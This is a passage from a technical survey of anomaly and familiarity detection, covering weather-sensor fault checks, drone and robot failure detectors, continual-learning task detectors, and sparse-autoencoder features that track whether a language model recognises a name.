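$$\prod_i P(s^i_t \mid s^i_{t-1}, r_t)\;\prod_j P(A_j \mid b_j)$$

Here $s^i_t$ is the state of sensor $i$ in hour $t$, and $r_t$ records whether a technician visited. $A_j$ is the strangeness score in view $j$, and $b_j$ is the number of sensors in that view that are assumed broken in the combination. Under the first product, a broken sensor is likely to stay broken until someone repairs it, and a technician may break a working one. The second product uses the relations between variables. For example, if temperature looks strange alone and together with humidity, but humidity alone looks normal, a broken thermometer explains all three scores.

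Four sensors over 24 hours have $2^{96}$ possible combinations of states, so the program searches step by step. In one example with three sensors, the log score is −8.03 if all of them work. Marking the first sensor as broken raises the score to −4.10, more than marking either of the others would. Also marking the third raises it to about −2.4. Adding the second would lower it to −3.7, so the program stops and reports the first and third as broken. It decides each hour's states only after seeing the next two hours, so later readings can change the diagnosis.

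Dietterich and Tematelewo tested the system on two years of data from four stations in Oklahoma. They had too few real faults, so they inserted frozen values, spikes and constant errors. Using several views gave higher precision than checking each sensor separately, at the same recall (the share of faults found). But precision never rose above 0.5 at any setting shown, so at least half of the alarms were false. Air pressure gave the best results and solar radiation by far the worst. The system had also learned what broken sensors look like from the same three kinds of inserted fault, so the test gives little evidence about how well it detects other kinds, such as those caused by wasps.

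Evidence from outside a weather station, such as radar and satellite data, can help distinguish a faulty rain reading from real heavy rain. In a recent comparison on heavy-rain reports from June 2022 to December 2024, four models built from many small decision trees all beat fixed rules such as regional limits. The best model raised precision by 0.110 and recall by 0.162, and its most informative inputs included radar echoes and satellite measurements of cloud-top temperature. But satellite data alone is unlikely to show whether a gauge is wrong. At one TAHMO school, satellite data sometimes showed rain when the gauge recorded none, and sometimes the reverse.

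### A rain gauge and its neighbours

Rain is harder to check than temperature because most days have none and a few have a lot. Dietterich and Tematelewo predict each station's rain from its neighbours in two steps. One model gives the probability $p$ of any rain, and another predicts the logarithm of the amount if it rains. The strangeness score is the negative log probability of the station's reading. A reading of zero scores about 3.0 if the neighbours are wet and $p$ is 0.95, but about 0.1 if they are dry and $p$ is 0.1. The full method includes an adjustment that can give zeros a higher score. In tests with simulated blockages, this score did better than five alternatives.

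RainQC, the version in daily use by 2023, fits a linear regression for each station on neighbours within roughly 100 km, and gives each station its own threshold. On 2 July 2023, one station reported 0.9 mm while its four neighbours reported between 7 and 41 mm. RainQC flagged the station because its score was 317, above its threshold of 220. The program checks only one day at a time and doesn't account for mountains between stations or repairs already under way. Oregon State University leaves the decision to a human analyst, who can open a ticket for a technician.

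Two cases in Oregon State University's *RainQC monthly anomaly report / January 2025* (2025) show why the analyst is necessary. On 30 January, station TA00158 reported 0.017 mm while its neighbours reported between 8 and 43 mm, and RainQC reasonably flagged it. RainQC also flagged TA00448, which reported 41.1 mm, although the two nearest stations reported 39.8 and 42.8 mm. TA00158 is one of the neighbours used to predict TA00448's rain, so its near-zero reading may have caused RainQC to flag a working gauge.

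In the other case, two stations were listed as 0 km apart. From 21 to 28 January, TA00101 reported no rain, and RainQC flagged it every day. TA00102 reported 24.48 mm on seven of those days and 23.545 mm on the other. Real rain almost never repeats to a hundredth of a millimetre, so TA00102, which wasn't flagged, is the more suspicious gauge and the one to inspect first. A single day's readings would show only that the gauges disagreed, and even the repetition doesn't prove that TA00101 was working.

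RainQC's monthly reports count flags rather than confirmed faults, so they can't be used to calculate a detection or false-alarm rate. Oregon State University's *RainQC monthly anomalies / April 2024* (2024) reports 234 flags for that month and 334 for April 2023. A NeurIPS talk description (2019) mentions another layer planned for TAHMO, which would use spatial statistics to recognise extreme weather and clear sensors flagged because of it.

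### Unmanned vehicles

An aircraft usually has no neighbour whose readings can be compared with its own, but its instruments can be checked against one another. If the altimeter freezes while the GPS shows a steady climb, the combination is strange even though each reading may be ordinary. *Online Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Vehicles* (Khalastchi, Kaminka and colleagues, 2011) used the Mahalanobis distance to detect such combinations during operation.

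Their program keeps a sliding window of recent readings, which it assumes are free of faults. It uses changes in each channel, measured in standard deviations, instead of raw values, because a vehicle's own actions should change its readings in related ways. For each channel, it finds the others that correlate with it in the current window, then computes the distance over that group. It has to update these groups because the correlations change. For example, moving the stick back changes an aircraft's height in level flight but mainly changes its heading in a steep turn. The program raises an alarm when the new distance is larger than every distance in the window.

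The main test used 15 simulated flights of 11 minutes, with 23 channels sampled four times a second. Each flight had four to six 35-second faults in the airspeed indicator, altimeter or compass. The detection rate was 1 and the false-alarm rate was 0.064. When the detector compared readings with a complete earlier flight instead of the window, it flagged everything, because no two flights are the same.

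The perfect detection rate is weak evidence, because a fault counted as detected if the program flagged at least one reading while it lasted, and 35 seconds contain 140 readings. A detector that flagged 6.4% of readings at random would find more than 99.9% of the faults, though real false alarms probably come in clusters, which would make lucky detections less common. The false-alarm rate also amounts to a wrongly flagged reading about every four seconds. The comparison with a version of the local outlier factor is better evidence. With thresholds chosen in hindsight so that both detectors found every fault, the method had fewer false alarms in every test.

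Khalastchi and colleagues also used two real flights into which the manufacturer had inserted faults. In one, a channel slowly decreased. In the other, a channel froze at a legal value. The method relies on correlations between channels, and this channel had little correlation with any other, so they had to lower the correlation limit to detect the fault. That brought in unrelated channels and raised the false-alarm rate to just over 0.09.

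The ground robot, a vacuum cleaner, had working sensors but was tangled in a string tied to a heavy cart. The string slowed it down in one run and stopped it in the other. The robot couldn't sense the string, but the program detected the anomaly in both runs. It gave the same kind of alarm for this change in the world as for a frozen altimeter.

Khalastchi and colleagues left finding the cause to future work, but suggested removing channels one at a time. Suppose three instruments measure altitude, with the same correlation of 0.95 as the two thermometers in the first section. Two read 2 standard deviations above average and the third reads 2 below. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 214. It falls to 4.1 without the third instrument, but only to 160 without either of the others, so most of the distance comes from the third instrument's disagreement with the other two. With only two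 instruments, removing either one leaves a squared distance of 4, so the calculation can't show which is wrong. Even with three, it can show which channel differs but not why. If two instruments share a faulty power supply, the method could single out the good one instead.

### Sorting anomalies by cause

In *Domain anomaly detection in machine perception*, Kittler, Christmas and colleagues propose a general way to sort anomalies by combining several measurements. A density model checks whether the input is an outlier, and a quality gauge measures problems in the data such as image noise. A classifier's confidence shows whether one label clearly fits best, and a second classifier labels the same input using its context. The two can disagree, as when one speech recognition model clearly identifies every sound in a word but the word is missing from another model's vocabulary. A drift monitor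 compares the distribution of many inputs with the training distribution.

If the two classifiers give label $\omega$ the probabilities $\tilde P(\omega)$ and $P(\omega)$, and their favourite labels are $\tilde\mu$ and $\mu$, their disagreement is

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\Big[\,|\tilde P(\tilde\mu)-P(\tilde\mu)| + |\tilde P(\mu)-P(\mu)|\,\Big]$$

It is 0 when they agree exactly about their favourites and approaches 1 when each is sure of a different label. These are some of the resulting diagnoses:

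| Data quality | Other evidence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Any | Noisy measurement; ignore the alarm |
| Good | Outlier | New kind of object |
| Good | Not an outlier, low confidence | Ambiguous input; no anomaly |
| Good | Parts familiar and confidently labelled, but the context disagrees | New combination of familiar parts |
| Good | Distribution shifts over time | Drift; adapt or replace the model |

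Kittler and colleagues tried this on a program built to follow singles tennis matches on video. They then showed it doubles, where the court includes an extra strip on each side. Suppose a ball lands in that strip and the first classifier gives "out" a probability of 0.95. Players sometimes keep hitting after a ball is out, but they rarely make more than three legal shots, so if at least four follow, the second classifier gives "out" a probability of 0. The disagreement is 0.95, the data is good and the first classifier was confident, so the likely cause is a change in the rules. If the ball had landed close to a line, the first classifier would have been unsure, and the program would have ignored the disagreement.

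In singles matches reserved for testing, the program raised no false alarms of this kind. On average, it found 7 of 44 anomalous events in one doubles match and 3 of 7 in another. Most of the events it missed were too close to a line for the camera to place reliably. The program ignores such doubtful measurements, which prevents false alarms but also hides real changes.

Counting the players was easier. Any single frame might include line judges and ball boys, so the program compared the distribution of counts over time with the distribution for singles. It identified every doubles match when it combined several stretches of play. But when the singles videos used to build the detector differed a lot in noise, the thresholds had to be looser, and the program missed more doubles matches when it had only a short stretch of play.

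The framework depends heavily on its measure of data quality, which Kittler and colleagues call a largely unexplored area. At TAHMO's adjacent stations, 0 mm and 24.48 mm are both ordinary amounts of rain, and only the combination is strange. A frozen sensor's signal has no noise, so if data quality meant lack of noise, the framework would classify these readings as a new combination of familiar parts, which is a change in the world. To flag the gauge as possibly faulty, it would need a quality check for repeated values. That check would have to treat zeros differently, because a working gauge also reports zero repeatedly through a dry week.

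The diagnosis matters because each cause has its own remedy. Dietterich suggests collecting examples and retraining when the cause is a new category. When something blocks a sensor's view, he suggests making the system more cautious or adding sensors that the obstacle doesn't affect.

### Missing readings, slow drift and faults in the training data

When a station sends no data, RainQC can't compute an anomaly score, so it gives that day a separate flag. In January 2025 it flagged only 43 readings as anomalous, but data were limited that month, so the low count doesn't mean that the gauges were working better.

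If only some values are missing, a detector can fill them in, but a bad guess can make normal data look anomalous. Suppose one of the two thermometers from the first section reads 2 and the other has failed. Filling the gap with the average, 0, gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 41, which looks like a serious fault. Filling it with 1.9, the value predicted from the working thermometer, gives 4. Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, compared five approaches and largely confirmed that predicting missing values works better than using averages. For isolation forests, they recommend following both branches wherever a tree splits on a missing value, then averaging the results, weighted by the share of training data on each side. Their analysis assumes that values go missing at random. A storm that cuts a station's phone connection violates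 this assumption, because the missing values are then likely to be extreme.

A detector that checks one day at a time can miss slow drift. If a partly blocked gauge catches 90% of the rain, it reports 9 mm on a day when neighbouring gauges indicate 10 mm, a difference too small to stand out. After 100 such days, it has reported 900 mm instead of 1,000. Dietterich (2024) proposed plotting each station's cumulative rain against the cumulative amount predicted from its neighbours, in a chart called a double-mass plot. The line stays roughly straight while the gauge works and bends when it starts to clog. A change in the region's climate should affect the neighbours too, so it should bend the line much less.

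A sliding window handles drift by treating recent readings as normal, but readings from a sudden fault soon enter the window too. In Khalastchi and colleagues' program, once the window contains only readings from a frozen altimeter, the lack of change counts as normal, so the program has to detect the fault before then.

Longer training periods have the same weakness. Dietterich and Zemicheal assume that anomalies are only a small fraction of the training data. If wasps had blocked a wind sensor for most of February 2019, SENSOR-DX's forest for those weeks would have learned that still air was normal. A year later it would have accepted a blocked sensor and might have flagged a clean one. Retraining on recent data, which Dietterich also raised in 2024, lets a model adapt to real changes in the weather but can also teach it to accept any fault that nobody has found and removed.

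## Robots and software agents that compare a new task with remembered ones

Dean Pomerleau, who developed NavLab's steering network in the early 1990s, trained separate networks for different kinds of road. The van could follow whichever network reconstructed the current camera image with the smallest error. Reconstruction error could therefore help to choose between sets of past experience, as well as to decide whether to trust one network.

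### One autoencoder for each task

Jacobson, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Task Detection in Continual Learning via Familiarity Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to systems that learn tasks one after another. Training an ordinary network on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks relied on, so the network can lose its ability to perform them. This is called catastrophic forgetting. A progressive neural network avoids it by adding a sub-network for each new task and freezing the old ones, but someone then has to specify the current task so that the right sub-network is used.

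A classifier trained to name the task would suffer from forgetting too. Jacobson and colleagues instead train a small autoencoder on each task's inputs alone and freeze it when that task's training ends. They call it a familiarity autoencoder, because they use its error, with the sign changed, as a familiarity score. If $d_k$ is the autoencoder for task $k$, the system chooses the task with the smallest error:

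$$\hat k = \arg\min_k \,\|x - d_k(x)\|^2$$

Suppose the autoencoders for Pong, Breakout and Boxing rebuild a frame with errors of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.25. The system then uses its Pong sub-network. The Pong autoencoder only has to rebuild the frame better than the others do, not perfectly.

The detector identified the correct one of nine Atari games in 99.96% of frames, although the researchers had chosen some games for their similar colours or style of play. An ordinary classifier trained on the games in sequence reached 77.58%. Adding noise to the test frames lowered the detector's accuracy to 89.44%, but a version built from variational autoencoders, which also learn how their compressed codes are distributed, still reached 99.89%.

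In another experiment, a progressive network repaired photographs of faces with seven kinds of damage, such as missing colour or added noise. The detector identified the damage correctly 99.6% of the time, and the repairs were as good as when the researchers supplied the correct damage type. The ordinary classifier scored 14.3%, the one-in-seven score it would get by always choosing the last task it had learned.

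In the third experiment, the system played five simplified Atari games. Its scores were close to those of the same network given the identity of the game, for example 17.0 against 18.3 in Breakout. According to the paper's abstract, the scores were above published ones for networks trained on a single game, but this was true of only two of the five games. In Space Invaders the system scored 11.6, compared with about 40 for the published network. Supplying the correct game raised this only to 11.8, so the low score came from poor play rather than from the task detector.

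*Task Detectors for Progressive Systems* (Jacobson, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that the detector misclassified frames from the very start of Pong, which the Atari version briefly shows in inverted colours. A changed task whose frames look familiar is harder to detect. If someone reversed the controls in Pong, the old sub-network would move the paddle the wrong way, but no comparison of single frames could detect the change because every frame would look the same as before. Jacobson suggests training the autoencoder to predict the next frame from the current frame and the player's action, since the same action would lead to a different frame once the controls were reversed, but he did not test this.

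### When no remembered task fits

A system that chooses the task with the smallest error will always choose one, even when none of them fits. If the three autoencoders had errors of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.48, the system would still choose Pong, although the error would be twenty times as large as in the first example. Softmax probabilities have a similar weakness.

High error from every autoencoder would suggest a new task, but Jacobson and colleagues did not test this. They supplied the boundaries between tasks during training and left detecting them automatically to future work. A threshold on the error would also have to account for some tasks having inputs that are harder to rebuild. Jacobson's 2020 version rescaled each autoencoder's scores according to their range in training, but this doesn't help if an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar inputs well, as the image generator in Li and colleagues'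 experiments did with striped textures.

Wang, Choi and colleagues (2022) had a related problem in *Toward Sustainable Continual Learning*. They had a probability model for each earlier task and wanted another to represent "none of these". A model trained on the new task's own images would almost certainly fit them best, so every task would look new. A general model trained on other images would almost never fit best, so no task would look new. Early experiments confirmed both problems, and they looked for a second kind of evidence instead.

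### Tasks that look alike and tasks that help

That second kind of evidence is whether what the system learned from an earlier task is useful for the new one. Ke, Liu and Huang (2021), in *Continual Learning of a Mixed Sequence of Similar and Dissimilar Tasks*, define similarity entirely in this way. To compare an earlier task $k$ with a new task $t$, their system freezes the features it learned from $k$ and trains only a small final layer on examples of $t$. It also trains a separate network on $t$ from scratch. If the network with the old features does better on examples held back from training, the system counts the tasks as similar. In terms of the average loss $\mathcal{L}$, the condition is

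$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{k\to t}(x),\,y)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\varnothing}(x),\,y)\big]$$

where $f_{k\to t}$ uses the features from task $k$ and $f_\varnothing$ starts from nothing. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its text makes clear that the old features must improve the result.)

Suppose a system has learned to read one person's handwriting and now has to read another's. If the old features give 58% accuracy on the held-back examples and a network trained from scratch gives 52%, the tasks count as similar. With ten times as many examples of the new handwriting, the network trained from scratch might reach 65%, and the same two tasks would count as dissimilar. The result therefore depends on how many new examples the system has, as well as on the tasks. It also depends on the network used for comparison, which in these experiments was half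 the size of the one with the old features.

In one experiment, the system learned 20 tasks in random order, ten with different sets of characters and ten with different people's handwriting. On the handwriting tasks it averaged 61.3%, compared with 52.4% for a separate network trained on each task. On the character-set tasks it did slightly worse than separate networks, with 92.9% against 94.4%.

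Mistaking dissimilar tasks for similar ones hurt performance far more than the reverse. The full system averaged 77.1% over all 20 tasks. The average fell to 73.4% when Ke and colleagues made the system treat every earlier task as dissimilar, and to 18.9% when they made it treat every earlier task as similar. The system protects the parts of its network that dissimilar tasks use and lets the parts that similar tasks use change, so treating every task as similar removes all protection. The loss of protection was not the only cause of the drop, because the average was still 72.9% when they treated every earlier task as similar and also removed the component that combines knowledge from earlier tasks.

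This test needs labelled examples of the new task and some training for every comparison. A robot that has just entered an unfamiliar room has no such examples and no time to train. Wang and colleagues estimate usefulness without training a new network, and combine the estimate with a measure of how similar the inputs are.

For the resemblance, they fit a probability model to each earlier task's images and calculate how well each model accounts for the new ones. If $p_j$ is the model for task $j$, $\pi_j$ is that task's prior probability and there are $n$ new images, task $j$'s share is

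$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_j\,p_j(x_i)}{\sum_m \pi_m\,p_m(x_i)}$$

For the usefulness, they pass the new images through the features learned for each earlier task and calculate how well those features match the new labels. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the basic measure is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{n}}, \qquad H_{ik} = \frac{c_{ik}\,(\pi - \arccos c_{ik})}{2\pi}$$

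Here $y$ is the list of labels and $c_{ik}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $k$. A lower $S$ is better. For two images whose features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, $S$ is about 1.5 if they have the same label and about 4.2 if they have different labels. The second score is higher because features that barely distinguish two images are a poor basis for putting them in different classes.

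The system reuses an earlier task's features only if that task comes first on both measures. In one case, an earlier task came first on only one. The new task was to tell five kinds of fish apart, and its images most resembled those of an earlier task about aquatic mammals. Many pictures in both had blue water in the background, and the dolphins and whales looked like sharks. But the features learned for the mammals were not the best match for the fish labels, so the system correctly treated the fish as a new task. The mammal features might still have been useful enough to beat a network trained from scratch under Ke and colleagues' test.

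Wang and colleagues also define similarity more narrowly than Ke and colleagues. Two tasks are similar only if they have the same classes and their images come from the same distribution, so tasks that use the same photographs with different sets of labels are dissimilar. By that definition, the system made the right decision between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on the image collection and the version of the system. Most of its mistakes were to reuse the wrong earlier task, though one version made no such mistakes on CIFAR-10. With reuse, the system took up 109 MB after 100 tasks with handwritten characters, compared with 4,530 MB for a separate network per task, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

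### Matching what a robot sees to its demonstrations

A robot also has to notice when a familiar task stops going as it did in training. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task a few times, often by controlling the robot remotely, and a network learns to reproduce the movements. The demonstrations usually show only successful runs, so the robot has no examples of failure. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, which compares what the robot sees with the demonstrations and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

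FIDeL divides each camera frame into patches and uses a pretrained vision network to turn each patch into a list of features. For every moment of the task, it stores the average and standard deviation of each feature across the demonstrations. As the robot works, FIDeL measures how far each current patch is from each stored patch, dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's standard deviation. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features.

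It then looks for the cheapest way to match the two sets of patches, which is an optimal transport problem. If $c_t(p,q)$ is the distance between stored patch $p$ at time $t$ and current patch $q$, and $\gamma_{pq}$ is how much of one it matches to the other, the cost is

$$W_t = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{p,q}\gamma_{pq}\,c_t(p,q)$$

FIDeL gives every patch the same weight and has to match all of that weight. The strangeness score is the lowest $W_t$ across all moments in the stored demonstrations.

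Suppose a frame has only two patches. In the demonstrations, a mug is on the left and bare table is on the right, but now the mug is on the right and the left is bare. Suppose also that the distance is 8 between a mug and bare table, and 1 between two views of the same thing. Comparing the patches position by position gives an average distance of 8. Optimal transport matches mug with mug and table with table, which gives an average distance of 1.

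This makes FIDeL tolerant of small movements, and searching over all moments lets it handle a robot that works faster or slower than the person did. But the same flexibility can hide errors. If the mug is supposed to be on the left, a score of 1 is misleadingly low. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each frame may still match some moment of a demonstration. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

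FIDeL sets its alarm by conformal prediction, the approach behind the conformal p-value. It uses half the demonstrations as its memory and the other half for calibration. One part of the calibration set gives the average score for each patch at each moment, and the other part shows how far normal runs stray from that average. FIDeL raises an alarm only when more than a chosen percentage of patches exceed their limits. The guarantee on false alarms is weak because a task has at most a few dozen demonstrations. If 24 demonstrations were split evenly at both stages, only six would be left to measure how far normal runs stray, and six examples can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in seven. The guarantee also assumes that a normal run by the robot looks like a demonstration controlled by a person.

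Rolland and colleagues collected a dataset called BotFails for their tests. It has ten tasks, including making coffee, sorting screws and measuring voltage, with both harmless anomalies and real failures. They also tested FIDeL on a soldering robot controlled by a learned policy. These are the AUROCs for separating anomalous frames from normal ones, before setting any threshold:

| Method | BotFails | Soldering |
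|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's comparison with demonstrations | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| Normalizing flow, size of the noise vector | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| Normalizing flow, density | 0.583 | 0.762 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.499 | 0.811 |
| Consistency of the robot's planned actions | not applicable | 0.536 |

FIDeL did best on both, although its score on BotFails was still low. The autoencoder did no better than guessing on BotFails. Jacobson and colleagues' detectors only had to find which of several autoencoders had the smallest error. Here, a single autoencoder's error had to separate normal from anomalous frames, which is much closer to what a system would need to recognise a new task.

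Many anomalies don't affect the robot's task, such as someone walking past in the background or a few spare screws lying on the bench. Kittler and colleagues sorted anomalies by cause, while FIDeL sorts them by whether they could interfere with the task. When FIDeL detects an anomaly, it uses a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text together, to classify the anomaly as harmless or a failure. The model receives a description of the task, the current frame, the matching frame from a demonstration and a map of the most unusual patches.

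This second stage made a large difference. On the soldering task, the share of normal frames that FIDeL correctly accepted dropped by 23 percentage points when the researchers counted harmless anomalies as normal. With the vision-language model added, FIDeL caught 85.8% of failures but correctly accepted only 74.8% of observations that showed no failure. The model also misclassified a few real failures as harmless. On BotFails, Rolland and colleagues report 17.38% higher failure-detection accuracy than existing methods.

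### Letting a person label the unfamiliar scenes

A human supervisor can make the same judgement and teach the robot at the same time. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2025) starts with one successful demonstration. An autoencoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and the system uses this embedding rather than the autoencoder's reconstruction error. It adds the time since the task began, because an open door may be a problem at one stage and expected at another.

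A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, then estimates the risk. It learns from images labelled 0 for safe and 1 for risky. If its prediction is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the risk score is

$$r = \min\big(1,\,\max(0,\,\mu+\sigma)\big)$$

The robot pauses when the risk $r$ exceeds 0.5 and asks the supervisor whether the scene is safe. A familiar safe image might have a prediction of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which add up to a risk of 0.15. For an image unlike any in the training data, the prediction falls back to 0, the same as for a safe image, so the robot pauses only if the standard deviation exceeds 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the risk is 0.9 and the robot pauses. But the largest possible standard deviation is fitted to the data, and if it came out below 0.5, the robot would not pause for an entirely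 new scene.

Vanc and colleagues report that the system reliably detected both known and new faults on a robot arm, with a single example of each new fault. An ordinary neural network did well only on faults from its training data. The researchers recorded the videos in a laboratory where lighting and camera shake were not a concern. In a factory, a change in lighting could make a safe scene look new, and the supervisor would have to label it.

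### Checking the assumptions behind a robot's skill

*Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (Cao, Crandall and colleagues, 2023) compares a robot's present situation with past runs by checking its designers' assumptions, for example that the wheels turn at the expected speed or that a path to the charger exists. For each assumption, the designers write a small program that checks whether it currently holds. The pattern of results describes how well the robot's methods suit the situation. Cameras can show that a scene has changed, but they may not show whether the robot can still do its job.

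Single checks are noisy, so the system smooths them over time. If $v(t)$ is the list of current results and $f(t)$ the smoothed list, then

$$f(t) = 0.3\,f(t-1) + 0.7\,v(t)$$

Suppose a check gives 1 while its assumption holds and 0 when it fails. One false failure after a long normal period lowers the smoothed value from 1 to 0.3, but the value then recovers to 0.79 and 0.94. If the failure is real and continues, the value keeps falling to 0.09 and then 0.027.

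Cao and colleagues trained detectors on these smoothed lists, using only normal runs because deliberately creating faults could damage a robot. Each detector learns a region that contains most of the normal examples and scores strangeness by distance from that region. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.968 in a simulated maze, where a robot had to find its charger, and 0.932 on a real robot arm arranging blocks, where the fault was a damaged vision system.

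The researchers tried many settings for each detector and reported only the best score, which biases these figures upward. Choosing settings by AUROC also requires examples of abnormal runs, which the method is supposed to do without. The detector can only detect a problem that affects at least one of the checks, so someone has to think of the relevant assumptions in advance.

The maze experiment also compares how strange each fault looked with how much it slowed the robot. Separation in this table is the average distance between normal and faulty examples, relative to the distances within each group. A value of 1 means no separation.

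| Condition | Separation from normal | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 96 seconds |
| Unexpected speed | 1.41 | 105 seconds |
| Pulling to one side | 1.51 | 184 seconds |
| Distorted camera image | 1.83 | 191 seconds |
| Noisy camera image | 1.97 | 254 seconds |
| Noisy image and pulling to one side | 2.10 | 300 seconds |

Runs were generally slower in stranger conditions. But the first two faults had about the same strangeness score, and one added 9 seconds while the other added 88. The score alone was therefore not a good basis for deciding whether the robot should carry on or ask for help.

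Knowing the type of fault would help a robot estimate how much harm the fault will do. Cao and colleagues compared a robot's current state with one stored example of each of three faulty conditions. When they added camera noise partway through a run, the state moved closer to the two examples that involved noise and not to the one that involved speed. They call this result preliminary, but it suggests that a robot may need very few examples of a fault to recognise it again.

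### Software agents that look up past experience

Software agents can keep written records of earlier work and retrieve the relevant ones. *RingMoClaw* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents, based on large language models, that try to improve programs for analysing satellite images. Some agents propose changes, prepare data and run experiments, while a separate Critic reviews the plans, data and results. The system stores lessons from its own experiments and knowledge from outside sources such as research papers.

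In each round, an agent receives the current task, the main weakness found so far, a summary of earlier attempts and retrieved experience. The Critic's score combines how well the agents completed the task, how much the change affected the weakness, and how relevant past experience is. The system uses this score to select experience and drop unpromising lines of work. A record of a failed attempt can therefore be as useful as a record of a success if it comes from a similar enough task.

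One simple way to score the similarity of two tasks is a weighted sum. Suppose an agent compares the type of task, the type of image, the main weakness, the size of the dataset and the available software, with similarities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.85, 0.6 and 1. If its designer gives these weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the total is

$$0.240 + 0.175 + 0.170 + 0.090 + 0.100 = 0.775$$

With a threshold of 0.75, the agent would reuse the earlier experience. Equally defensible weights of 0.20, 0.30, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10 would lower the score to 0.7475, and the agent would start from scratch. When a score is this close to the threshold, the designer's choice of weights determines whether the agent reuses the experience.

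Kang and colleagues report that RingMoClaw improved object detection by 1.84% over the original model and needed at least 40% fewer rounds than existing systems for automated research. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the retrieved experience contributed. A test like Ke and colleagues' could measure that contribution and help choose the weights. It would run the agent on the same new tasks with and without the retrieved records, and count an earlier task as similar only if its records improved the result.

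## A language model that recognises the names it knows

An agent like RingMoClaw can look up written records of its earlier work, but a language model has no such record of its training. What it learned is spread across its weights. A given athlete or film may have appeared in its training text thousands of times or never, and many models answer questions fluently either way. Researchers call a false or unsupported answer a hallucination. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features inside several models that respond to whether a name is familiar. It is less clear how much a model relies on these features when it answers or declines.

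### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model splits text into tokens and computes an embedding for each token at every layer. The individual numbers in an embedding rarely have a clear meaning, because the model represents many more patterns than it has numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate these patterns. NavLab's autoencoder compressed its input, but a sparse autoencoder converts the embedding $x$ into a much longer list of features $a$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the embedding from that list:

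$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a charge $\lambda$ for each active feature:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and five active features leave an error of 2, for a total of 2.5. Activating a sixth feature that lowers the error to 1.95 would raise the total to 2.55, so training discourages it. Because of this penalty, each feature tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, which researchers identify from the texts that activate it.

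### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the database Wikidata. They asked Gemma 2, a family of Google models, to complete facts about each one, such as a film's director. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

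The researchers then looked at the embedding of the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for known names is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do, and its score for unknown names is the reverse. To find features that worked for every type of entity, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature with scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20 would therefore rank below one with 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.58.

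The features that best distinguished known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. In the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features distinguish new songs from old ones on average, but in the same Gemma model the unknown-name feature was active on only 53% of the new titles, and the known-name feature on 6%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13.4%.

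Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features and the probability of the token on ordinary web text, at most 0.067 in any of the three models. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the features only track how predictable each token is, which was plausible because the end of a famous title is easy to guess from its beginning.

### Changing the features

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction $d_j$, its row in $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the embedding:

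$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$$

This is called steering. The researchers tested it with 100 questions about unknown entities on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, whose training had included examples of declining to answer. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that nothing could write in that feature's direction, it declined far less often.

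Boosting the known-name feature had a weaker effect. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but boosting the feature made it invent an answer. The overall rate of declining fell only slightly, and in Llama it did not fall at all.

The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Parts of the model called attention heads copy information about the name to the place where the answer begins. Boosting the unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, so less information reached the answer. This effect was clear in Gemma 2 2B and Llama. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, only one of ten comparisons showed the top unknown-name feature lowering attention significantly more than a random feature did.

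### Declining by default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Recognising a name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to Jordan activate the "known answer" features. These suppress the model's default tendency to decline, and it answers "Basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, nothing suppresses that tendency, and the model replies that it can't find a record of him. The researchers could make it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin by artificially activating the "known answer" features.

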